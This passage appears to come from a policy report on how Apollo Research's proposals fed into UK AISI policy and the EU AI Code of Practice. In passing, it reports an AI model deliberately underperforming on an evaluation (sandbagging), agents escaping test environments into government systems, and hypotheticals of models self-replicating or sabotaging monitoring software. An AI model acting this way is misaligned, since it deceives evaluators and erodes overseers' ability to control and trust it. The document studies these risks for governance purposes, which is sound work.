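The domestic half of the request has made less progress. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still proposing much the same role for AISI that Apollo had asked for in 2023. They said it should "anchor" the British assurance industry, for example by helping to set the standard that firms must meet to test AI used in critical infrastructure. They acknowledged that this would exceed AISI's remit as a security research body and that ministers would have to decide to widen it.

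The grants came less than two years after Apollo asked for them. On 3 July 2025 the AI Security Institute (2025) advertised a Challenge Fund offering £50,000 to £200,000 per project to experts anywhere in the world, with applications due by 1 August. The government also funds research on unintended autonomous behaviour and loss of control through the Alignment Project. Apollo had an interest in this advice, because it was a testing organisation asking the state to fund testing organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a reasonable case that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest asset and should do what nobody else can. AISI had already been running grant schemes for over a year when they made this argument.

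### Inspection by consent

AISI has done much of what Apollo meant by reviews, though it has no power to require them. It had tested a frontier model before release by early 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Beaumont reported that AISI found dozens of weaknesses when it tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons.

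Companies cooperate partly because they get free scrutiny from people who can see government intelligence. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a state testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that AISI worked as fast as a technology start-up.

This arrangement failed for a time in September 2026. The White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers had lobbied the companies and the US government at a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York to keep AISI's access. By then AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's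 Gemini 4 Argon.

The statutory inspection powers Apollo wanted would have helped, but they could not have guaranteed access against American opposition. They would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse the White House, and ministers could have bargained with legal powers instead of relying on goodwill. But the firms that build most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might have released its model later in Britain.

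AISI's advice, like its requests for models, is not legally binding. On 30 November 2026 Burnham had AISI publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks, and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. Apollo's third step would have obliged the government to reply to advice like this. Burnham chose to respond, but a less interested successor could ignore the next letter.

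### The law that has not arrived

Britain has adopted neither licensing nor the broader frontier-AI law that licensing would have needed. Sunak's government shifted a little in February 2024. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it predicted that all countries would eventually want some mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but thought Britain's existing approach was enough for now. Labour promised binding rules but has not produced a bill.

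By December 2025, ministers were describing their policy without mentioning that promise. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government is dealing with the risks of more capable AI through AISI's tests, research funding, work with security agencies and foreign partners, and a "context-based" approach in which regulators look at how people use AI. The alternative it mentions is "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules", an unflattering description of the government's manifesto commitment.

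The argument had reopened by autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework. These include the lack of statutory access to models, which corresponds to Apollo's fourth step, and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, which a licensing regime would normally provide. The MPs also raised the controls on models that companies use internally, a subject Apollo has published on since 2025. In their summary, the MPs do not credit any outside organisation with the list.

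The closest the government has come to legislation is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers tabled on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest measure that would help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause far more broadly. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier", and ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and punish it if it refused.

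Parliament is close to enacting a version of Apollo's fourth step, through a law about something else, if Smith's reading is right, but not if the narrower one is. The secondary legislation will contain the detail and may settle the question. The bill is not yet law, and on 30 November Burnham was still promising that the government would pass it.

Smith opposes the clause because Britain has no general-purpose model developer and depends on early access to American and Chinese models, partly to fix its own cyber weaknesses. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure is some evidence that stricter rules slow releases. But Britain had no frontier-AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7%.

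### Security, secrecy and emergencies

The taskforce was already focusing on national security when Apollo called for that focus. In the same document, Apollo congratulated the taskforce on an advisory board that spanned AI research and national security. By May 2024 the board included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, and AISI had tested models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological work. AISI also studied political persuasion, a less obvious item on Apollo's list, with more than 76,000 participants. When AISI changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, it confirmed a direction that the taskforce had chosen before Apollo wrote.

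AISI never acquired the power to halt publications. It may have informal understandings with companies about sensitive findings, but a confidential process would be hard to see from outside. The proposal was also the least developed of the set. Apollo did not explain who would decide what counted as "strategically sensitive" or how a researcher could challenge the decision, and a state body that can suppress research papers needs rules for both.

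The government took three years to commit publicly to emergency planning. AISI ran exercises with national security partners during 2025, but Narayan did not announce "the first steps" towards a plan for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm until October 2026. The Cabinet Office said such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed for. AISI is working on the plan with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and almost exactly the partner Apollo named.

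Apollo's example of the danger was a model spreading illegally, whereas ministers now worry about agents that exceed their instructions. When Narayan introduced the plan, he referred to his September statement about incidents with such agents. Those incidents explain the plan's timing much better than a document from 2023 does.

### Early warning from developers

On 6 February 2025 Apollo published a more technical proposal about what companies should tell governments and when. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers had promised to adopt safety frameworks to keep the risks from their models tolerable. These frameworks generally set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must take precautions. But a threshold may give no warning until the model is already dangerous.

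Apollo proposed breaking each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model would need first. Developers would report these to AISI and its American counterpart as they appeared. The scheme groups these capabilities into zones by how close they bring a model to the full ability.

Suppose the dangerous ability is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there. A model that can rent a server if given an account and a budget would be in an outer zone, since plenty of harmless software can do this. If it can also obtain money and get past identity checks, it moves to a middle zone, and the developer informs the two institutes. If it can also copy its own weights without permission, and fails only at doing all these tasks in sequence, it is in the innermost zone. The institutes then know that the model is one skill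 short of the threshold, and they can run their own tests and prepare defences before the next version arrives.

A government that hears when a model reaches the middle zone may have months to prepare, instead of having to react once the model crosses the threshold. But the scheme assumes that models gain abilities in a rough order, and a new model could skip a zone. It also relies on tests that a model might deliberately fail, a problem Apollo's own experiments had documented two months earlier. And companies would have to hand over commercially valuable details of unreleased models, which they will do reluctantly unless the institutes can keep those details secret.

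Britain has not made such reports compulsory. The ten gaps that the committee identified in November 2026 included safety evidence before release and mandatory incident reporting, so developers had no general duty to disclose even much less alarming things than a nearly self-replicating model. AISI has adopted a similar idea in its own testing. Beaumont says it developed a benchmark during 2025 to track early signs of self-replication, but does not mention Apollo in connection with it. AISI looks for these signs itself, whereas Apollo's scheme would require developers to report them. It is unclear whether American officials ever took up the proposal. The White House's request in September 2026 conflicted with its aim, because the scheme needs both institutes to learn of a danger early.

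### Why ministers spent but did not legislate

The requests that mainly needed money and staff did much better than those that needed an Act of Parliament, partly for procedural reasons. Sunak's government had funded the taskforce before Apollo gave any advice, and ministers could expand it without a new law. A bill needs parliamentary time, and ministers must first agree on its contents. Britain has had three prime ministers since 2023, Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham. The institute survived and stayed funded under all three. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for a package that includes cyber defence, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

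The companies' position matters at least as much. They could benefit from AISI's testing and withdraw if it became a burden, whereas a licence would bind them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Labour may have held back for fear of losing overseas investment, especially from America. In opposition, Peter Kyle had attacked Sunak for failing to impose binding requirements on these companies. As technology secretary, he said that some of them were outspending the "entire British state" on innovation, and recommended "a bit of sense of humility".

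AISI's success may also have weakened the case for a law. Ministers could point to tests that companies already accepted, as they did in the 2025 factsheet, and giving the institute a regulator's powers might have damaged the friendly relations with companies that its testing relied on. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Apollo had presented the five steps as each building on the last, but the early steps may have made the later ones look less necessary, at least until the White House intervened.

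This explanation does not account for emergency plans, which needed neither a new law nor much money but still took three years, probably because no minister before 2026 expected to use them.

### Whose ideas were they?

Several of Apollo's requests were for things the government was already doing or others had already proposed. The middle column of the table draws on Ritchie and colleagues and on Apollo Research's own text.

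| Apollo's request, October 2023 | Already in place or proposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub for evaluations | Taskforce with £100 million; evaluation on the summit's agenda | AISI since November 2023; free testing software since May 2024 |
| Grants to outside researchers | State had funded AI research for years | Challenge Fund since July 2025 |
| Legal duty to answer technical advice | In climate law | Not adopted |
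| Inspections | Open letter of March 2023 sought new AI regulators | Voluntary tests since early 2024; disputed clause in a bill since October 2026 |
| Licensing | Same letter sought strict certification | Not adopted |
| National security focus | Advisory board already covered it | In AISI's tests by April 2024 and its name since February 2025 |
| Screening of publications | Unclear | No power to halt publication |
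| Emergency plans | Unclear | Government announced work in October 2026 |

The open letter in the table is the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues list Ian Hogarth among its signatories. He took charge of the taskforce three months after the letter, so he had already endorsed the idea of an AI regulator when Apollo told the taskforce that Britain might need one.

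The third row is the most useful for judging Apollo's influence, because the duty to respond, borrowed from the Climate Change Act, is the only unusual detail in Apollo's list. It has not appeared in any government bill. The requests that succeeded were generally ones that many others could have made, and neither AISI's 2024 progress report nor the ministerial statements of late 2026 credit Apollo with any of them.

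The taskforce had its money, its leader and its focus on safety by June 2023, only weeks after Apollo opened and four months before Apollo published its advice. Apollo could plausibly still have helped the taskforce that year without originating any of its policies. Written support from a technical group may help officials who already favour a policy win an argument inside government, and such help rarely shows in the final text.

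## Apollo's positions and the text of the EU Code of Practice

Apollo's British advice included one unusual request, a legal duty on ministers to answer their technical advisers, which no bill adopted. Its advice to the EU is easier to compare with the result, because the experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice published three drafts before the final text. Readers can often find the month an idea first appeared.

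### Too late for the Act, in time for the Code

EU legislators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, seven months after Apollo was founded. Apollo had addressed its policy recommendations in autumn 2023 to the British government. By May 2024 it was in touch with the new AI Office, but the European Parliament had already approved the Act in March, and the member states gave their final approval on 21 May. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) dates the organisation's main European effort to the second half of 2024 and describes it as work on implementing the Act.

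Apollo therefore can't take real credit for the statute. Before Apollo's main EU work began, negotiators had already settled the duties in Article 55 to test models with state-of-the-art methods and to report serious incidents. Someone at Apollo may have talked to a negotiator in 2023, but Apollo doesn't claim this in its update, which names many institutions it has advised.

Legislators left open which tests count as state of the art, and the Code of Practice filled this gap at a time that suited Apollo. An opening consultation closed in September 2024, and the drafters started in October and published two drafts before the end of the year. For 2025, Apollo planned to concentrate on AI that companies use only in-house and to shift staff time towards Britain and the United States. An idea that first appeared in the third draft or later is therefore somewhat less likely to have come from Apollo,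 though Apollo could still have sent further comments.

### How thirteen experts wrote the Code

The AI Office picked thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and their independence, including from financial interests. They divided the work among four groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the first, on transparency and copyright. The other three wrote what became the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald's group covered assessing systemic risk, Yoshua Bengio's covered technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake's covered how companies govern themselves.

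In each round the chairs published a draft, participants and observers sent written comments by a tight deadline, and the chairs revised the text. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November and asked for comments by 28 November. The second draft followed in December, the third in March 2025 and the final version on 10 July, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

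The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that the opening consultation drew 427 submissions and the survey on the first draft another 354. The chairs also ran separate workshops for AI companies and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. Apollo does not market a general-purpose model, so it presumably took no part in the company workshops.

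The Code got shorter as it was drafted, so an idea of Apollo's could appear in one draft and be cut from a later one. The second draft contained 19 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, many with numerical targets. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 and dropped the targets. The final safety chapter has 10.

### What Apollo put on the record

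Apollo was one of the "participants to the Code of Practice process", according to its 18-month update. It also contributed to standards work in JTC 21, the joint committee on AI of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The standards work could matter for longer than the Code, because the Code's chairs described it in the first draft as a bridge until the EU adopts formal standards.

Apollo also published an opinion article, *The AI Act compliance deadline: harnessing evaluations for innovation and accountability*, in the Brussels news outlet Euractiv. The update lists it among Apollo's efforts to raise public understanding of evaluations. Such an article may help make a subject familiar in Brussels, but its effect on a particular clause cannot be traced.

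Participants sent their comments on the drafts through closed surveys, and Apollo does not appear to have published its own. This is the biggest hole in the evidence, since those comments would show what wording Apollo asked for and when. The best substitute is Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions*, a page from 2024 that summarises six months of submissions and meetings, including some with people at the AI Office. It sets out five positions:

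1. Evaluations alone are insufficient. Apollo wanted "defence-in-depth", which means several layers of protection, and independent checks on the evaluations themselves. It also promoted tests based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
2. Developers should test across a system's whole life: before, during and after training, and before they start using it in-house. Testers should take account of the system's "available affordances", roughly the tools and opportunities it has to act on the world.
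3. Governments should connect test results to records of real incidents. They could then keep the evaluations that work and drop the ones that do not.
4. The third-party evaluation sector needs building up, with a code of conduct, shared norms, a network of selected evaluators and eventually certification. Somebody should also "evaluate the evaluators".
5. Governments should monitor AI capabilities internationally, so that they can agree on red lines, respond together to emergencies and perhaps negotiate treaties or cross-border licences.

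The Act already partly covered the second and third positions. Recital 114, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, calls for measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents. Only the details of these two positions can therefore count as evidence of Apollo's influence.

The table follows five subjects from the first two drafts to the final chapter.

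| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | "Loss of human oversight", with evasion and deception as examples | Inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Sandbagging | No provision | Providers strive to minimise it | Providers use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise it |
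| Scientific rigour | "High", but undefined | Four criteria with numerical targets | Three criteria, no targets |
| Safety margin | No provision | "Considerable" | "Appropriate" |
| Testers' access to models | "Enough" access | Gradual move towards white-box access | "Adequate" access, including to internals where appropriate |

### Deception enters the text

On its positions page, Apollo called deception "a horizontal layer underpinning other risks", meaning that it can undermine tests for every other danger. Of all Apollo's ideas, this one has the strongest case for inclusion in the Code.

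In the first draft, the chairs told providers to get the best performance they could out of a model during a test, using better prompts, extra training and enough computing power. This guarded against testers who don't try hard enough, but the draft had no provision for a model that deliberately underperforms. A month later, the second draft committed providers to strive for methods that minimise "strategic model underperformance on an evaluation", and named sandbagging as an example.

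The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is firmer and drops the word "striving". Under Appendix 3.2, providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise "the risk of model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". The rule covers tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control, which is what Apollo meant by a horizontal layer. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", which closely matches what Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it deliberately scored badly on Apollo's arithmetic exam.

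Apollo published the results of that exam in December 2024, the month of the second draft. The drafters could have read the paper, heard about the results from Apollo beforehand, or taken the idea from one of the other 353 submissions. There is still a fairly good case that it came from Apollo, because the subject is specialised, the provision appeared while Apollo was taking part, and few organisations had data of this kind. The case is weakened by the first draft, which already listed a tendency to deceive and "situational awareness" (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) as sources of risk. The chairs were therefore thinking about deceptive models before the paper came out, and could easily have gone from there to deceptive test results without Apollo.

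A second provision concerns models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. In its December 2024 update, Apollo recommended that developers monitor the reasoning of the most capable models for signs of scheming. The second draft did not list this among the ways to monitor a model after release, but the final chapter lists monitoring "hidden chains-of-thought" that outsiders cannot see. It also gives a model's reasoning becoming less legible as an example of what providers should report to the AI Office, a year and a half before AISI measured that trend. But OpenAI had already used a monitor to check o1-preview's output for deception in 2024, so the drafters could have taken the idea from a company's practice.

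Loss of control is one of four "specified" risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, even if the signatory considers the subject too speculative. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The final definition of loss of control lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes.

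Loss of control stayed on the list of risks, but large-scale illegal discrimination, which the second draft had also included, did not. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Apollo can take only a little credit for the continued inclusion of loss of control, because Recital 110 of the Act, which the drafters cite as a basis for their list, already mentions unintended problems of control over AI.

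### Rigour, margins and a missing method

Apollo's first position built on the essay *We need a Science of Evals*. The first draft of the Code called for evaluations of "high scientific rigour" but did not define the term, and it asked participants what the gold standard should be. The second draft set out four criteria. The chairs wrote in a note that most of the changes came from requests to clarify terms such as "scientific rigour". Participants therefore influenced this part of the text, but the chairs did not name any of them.

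Three of the criteria survive in Appendix 3.1:

- Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself. If a model fails to break into a practice server because the server has crashed, the test has measured a fault in the equipment.
- External validity means that the result is a guide to behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that other researchers can repeat the test and get a consistent result.

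The fourth, portability, was how easily other teams could run the same test on their own systems. It disappeared along with the targets, one of which was for half of the evaluations behind the highest risk tier to have been reproduced. Without such figures, the AI Office has to judge case by case whether a test is rigorous enough. This allows it to use good judgement, but also lets a company argue that nearly any test qualifies.

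The external validity standard in Appendix 3.1 is awkward for Apollo's own work. Summerfield and colleagues found scheming research weakest on external validity, because the scenarios may not resemble real use. A company that received an unwelcome result from such a test could cite the appendix to dispute it.

Under the Code, providers define risk tiers for each danger, mostly by what a model can do, and decide in advance what each tier requires. Measure 4.1 also requires them to leave a safety margin for possible errors in the tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company sets a tier at completing eight of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack, and its new model completes seven. If the testers think better tools could add one or two steps, the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code doesn't prescribe the size of the margin,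 and the drafters changed its description from "considerable" to "appropriate" between the second draft and the final text.

A margin of this sort follows from the view that evaluations alone are insufficient, but engineers have long built margins into bridges, and the Code could have included one without Apollo's suggestion. The same applies to the rest of Apollo's first position. Signatories must combine evaluations with literature reviews, incident data, risk modelling and monitoring after release, and add safeguards and security. This is defence in depth, but it is also ordinary risk management, and the chairs noted in the second draft that they wanted to stay close to existing standards in that field.

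The Code does not require providers to run interpretability tests, the more distinctive part of Apollo's position. Interpretability was one of Apollo's two main research areas in 2024, and Apollo said in its update that it hoped tests of a model's internals would "eventually" become a required tool. The final chapter gives eight examples of evaluation methods, from question-and-answer sets to simulations, and interpretability is not among them. Testers may get access to a model's activations, which would make such tests possible.

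### Testing over a model's life

The first draft proposed testing during training at regular milestones, for example after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The second draft suggested testing after every two- to fourfold increase. In the final text, providers choose their own trigger points, explain them, and run lighter tests when a model reaches them. At a minimum, they must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

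This broadly matches Apollo's second position but falls short on the point Apollo cared about most. The second draft required an assessment before a provider deployed a model "internally or externally". The final chapter makes the full assessment mandatory only for market release. Whether the Act itself covers models that stay inside the company is a separate legal dispute.

Apollo had also asked for "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The final chapter requires nearly the same thing, though it does not use the term. Providers must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's risks and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail.

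Apollo's second position relied on affordances, a concept it had developed in an earlier paper, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. From the first draft of the Code to the final chapter, "affordances" appears beside capabilities and propensities as something providers must assess. Most lawyers would not use the term, so its presence suggests Apollo's influence but does not prove it, because psychologists and designers have used the word for decades and several of the thirteen drafters work on AI professionally.

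### Incidents

The final chapter turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines that run from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
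- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

Apollo had asked for a link between incidents and tests. The Code makes this link within each company. Providers must use information about incidents and near misses when they identify risks, and must update their report to the AI Office if an incident undermines their reasons for considering a model acceptable. The safety margin must also reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company whose earlier tests missed a problem should set a wider margin next time.

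Apollo had wanted governments to learn from incident data and use it to decide which evaluations to fund and which evaluators to stop using. The final chapter does not give the AI Office that task. The second draft came a little closer by committing providers to review their evaluations every six months and retire those that had proved ineffective, but the final chapter has no such fixed review.

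### The quarrel over outside evaluators

Apollo had a direct interest only in its fourth position, on third-party evaluation, because it sells evaluations. Industry also fought this position hardest.

Under the first draft, providers would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The chairs admitted that the evaluation industry was immature and asked who would count as an appropriate evaluator. The second draft added a promise to work towards giving more testers grey- and white-box access, meaning partial or full access to a model's internals.

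Microsoft wrote *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned two-page reply held in the German parliament's lobbying register. The company's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry in Berlin on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). The survey on the second draft had closed almost four weeks earlier, but sending the reply to a ministry was sensible because the chairs were also meeting representatives of national governments.

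Microsoft objected to giving external evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access to models and enough time, engineering help and computing power. It argued that this went far beyond current norms, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. For models already on the market, it wanted credit for other outside scrutiny, such as external research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

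In April Microsoft sent the ministry a longer paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which went further and asked the drafters to make external assessment optional. Microsoft argued that Recital 114 lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate, so a Code that insists on external testing goes beyond the Act. This has some force, but the Code is voluntary, and a company that prefers to test its own models can prove compliance another way. Microsoft also argued that it was too soon to rely on external assessors, because few qualified ones exist and nobody has agreed standards for judging them. Apollo accepted almost the same premise, describing the sector on its positions page as being in its early stages, but concluded that this is the moment to shape it.

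| Microsoft's request | Final chapter |
|---|---|
| Make external assessment optional | Required before release, with two exceptions |
| Remove "non-restrictive" access | "Adequate" access |
| Less emphasis on white- and grey-box access | Access to activations, gradients and reasoning "as appropriate", with regard to security |
| No targets for engineering hours | No targets |
| Make reports of near misses voluntary | Near misses remain, but only in later reports on a serious incident |
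| Remove harmful manipulation from the main list of risks | Still on the list |

Microsoft got softer wording on access but lost on the principle. Others also pushed for changes, so the changes can't all be due to Microsoft. In an open letter, twelve digital industry associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German association Bitkom (2025) found the final text simpler and closer to the Act, but still complained that the testing duties were very extensive and vaguely worded.

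The principle's practical effect depends on two exceptions in Appendix 3.5. One lets a provider skip outside testing for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the provider must know of no other reason to expect more risk. This lets a company release a minor update without hiring outside testers. An early form of this exception was already in the first draft, which described less need for thorough measures when a new model resembles one in safe use, so it was not a concession to Microsoft.

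The other exception applies when a provider looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The provider must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. It must also justify the omission to the AI Office. This exception could become the usual case if evaluators stay scarce or if providers offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept. This is a practical reason for the larger sector Apollo wants, because each competent new evaluator makes the exception harder to use.

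The Code sets good conditions for outside testing where it happens. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and providers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission. After release, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exemption for similarly safe models. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Access on these terms would have let Apollo read o1's hidden reasoning, which it could not do in 2024.

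The Code omits most of Apollo's plans for professionalising the evaluation sector. Its final chapter requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security, but it does not provide for certification, a code of conduct, an official network or any assessment of the evaluators themselves. Providers choose their own evaluators and explain the choice to the AI Office. This requirement is a weak check on a company that prefers a lenient evaluator.

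### The international position

The Code reflects Apollo's fifth position least. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and must tell the AI Office about developments that change the wider picture of risk, such as a much cheaper training method. They must also take account of relevant information from bodies that the AI Office endorses, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. These measures help the EU monitor growth in AI capabilities, but they don't create the exchange between governments that Apollo had in mind, and a voluntary European code could not have included a treaty or a cross-border licence.

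### Other possible sources

The drafters knew about most of these subjects independently of Apollo. Bengio chaired the international scientific report on AI safety. The second draft lists that report's interim version as one of four benchmarks for choosing systemic risks, along with the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a United Nations interim report and an OECD paper. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of Schaake's group, co-wrote the history of British AI policy cited earlier and knew AISI's work well.

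The Code also drew on companies' work. Under the second draft, signatories writing their own safety frameworks had to take account of published ones, like those leading developers had promised at the Seoul summit. The Code's risk tiers closely resemble the thresholds in those frameworks. Other participants wanted the same things as Apollo. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement for external evaluations and reported that the drafters had acted on feedback about earlier versions, but did not claim sole credit.

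The drafters did credit an outside organisation in the security provisions. The second draft set the required level of protection at "SL3", a level from a scale devised by the American research institute RAND, and the final chapter still gives RAND's report on protecting model weights as an example of relevant guidance. The drafters did not credit Apollo or anyone else in the provisions on sandbagging, rigour and external evaluation.

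### Who signed

The evaluation duties bind only signatories that have a model in the systemic-risk class. Microsoft signed despite its objections, alongside Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission's list of full signatories also includes Cohere and IBM, according to a page by AI for Less Suffering that quotes the Commission. The same page describes a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to keep the companies' interpretations of the Code consistent. The taskforce may settle what vague terms like "adequate access" mean in practice, but evaluators are not signatories.

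xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains everything Apollo could plausibly have influenced. Meta did not sign the Code. Article 55 still applies to any Meta model in the systemic-risk class, but Meta has not committed under the Code to check for sandbagging or to give an outside evaluator access.

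## Apollo's legal arguments on internal models and evaluator access

The Code of Practice requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, but not before a company uses it internally. Apollo has tried to fill this gap by arguing that the AI Act already covers many models that companies never release. It has similarly argued that the existing duty to test models properly requires giving evaluators access to a model's internals. This approach suits a small organisation because a regulator, and eventually a court, can adopt a new reading of an existing law without a parliamentary majority.

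### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the December 2025 memorandum in which Apollo set out its legal case. That April, Charlotte Stix and colleagues had explained in Apollo's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) why such internal deployment matters.

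In a summary of the report, Apollo Research describes the incentive for AI companies to keep their best models in-house. Research talent is an AI company's scarcest resource, so a model that can do some of the researchers' work may be worth more to the company in-house than on sale. Using it internally speeds up research, which leads to a better model, which speeds up research again. A company that expects only one firm to win the AI race might never release its best model.

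Stix and colleagues are most concerned about two outcomes. The first is loss of control. An in-house agent may need permission to change the company's code, its training runs or the tools that monitor other models, which no outside customer would get. A scheming model assigned to tidy up the software that monitors its successor for misbehaviour could leave a small flaw that would remain for every later model. The second is a concentration of power, in which a company gains an enormous advantage over its rivals and over governments without anyone outside knowing.

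Both outcomes depend on AI doing much more of the research than it did in 2025. Pistillo accepted that companies could not yet automate the whole process, but they are trying to. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026, announced that month that it had succeeded, and wants a true automated researcher by March 2028.

The American evaluator METR had raised the subject three months before Apollo, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). METR compared tests before release to crash tests for cars, which make sense because a car mainly endangers its customers, but an AI model can do damage while it is still in the laboratory. METR included its own past work, along with AISI's and Apollo's, among the efforts that had focused on testing before release.

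*AI Behind Closed Doors* also came out late for the Code of Practice, the month after the chairs published their third draft. The final text dropped the second draft's requirement to assess a model before internal use, which moved the Code away from Apollo's position on the subject Apollo cared about most in 2025.

A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, but the AI Act has no such clause.

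### Four routes into the Act

In its summary of the memorandum, Apollo Research concedes that internal models are "not obviously" within the AI Act's scope. Pistillo therefore offers four readings of Article 2(1), which defines whom the Act applies to. All four concern AI systems. A system is a model (the trained network) together with whatever it needs to do a job, such as an interface, software tools and permission to use them.

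The most direct reading relies on the Act's coverage of companies that put systems into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its Paris office an in-house AI tool seems to fit this wording exactly. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Act covers providers who put systems into service in the EU, wherever they are based.

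Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as "placing on the market". This is harder to argue, because a company that keeps a tool for itself does not seem to put it on any market. Under the Act, the phrase means first supplying a system for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Pistillo takes the meaning of commercial activity from two other EU texts. The Commission's guide to product rules describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 regulation extends it to goods that a trader uses in its own business. On that basis, a company that gives its staff an AI tool to make them more productive would be placing the tool on the market. Pistillo doubts, as a court probably would, that this fits the natural meaning of the words, and points out that it would leave very little difference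 between placing on the market and putting into service.

The Act also applies to "deployers" located in the EU, meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority, wherever its developer is based. In a footnote, Pistillo suggests that technical staff in the EU could be deployers if they use a coding agent that their employer built overseas. But the deployer seems more likely to be the employer or its European subsidiary, since employees don't usually have the authority to decide which tools the company adopts.

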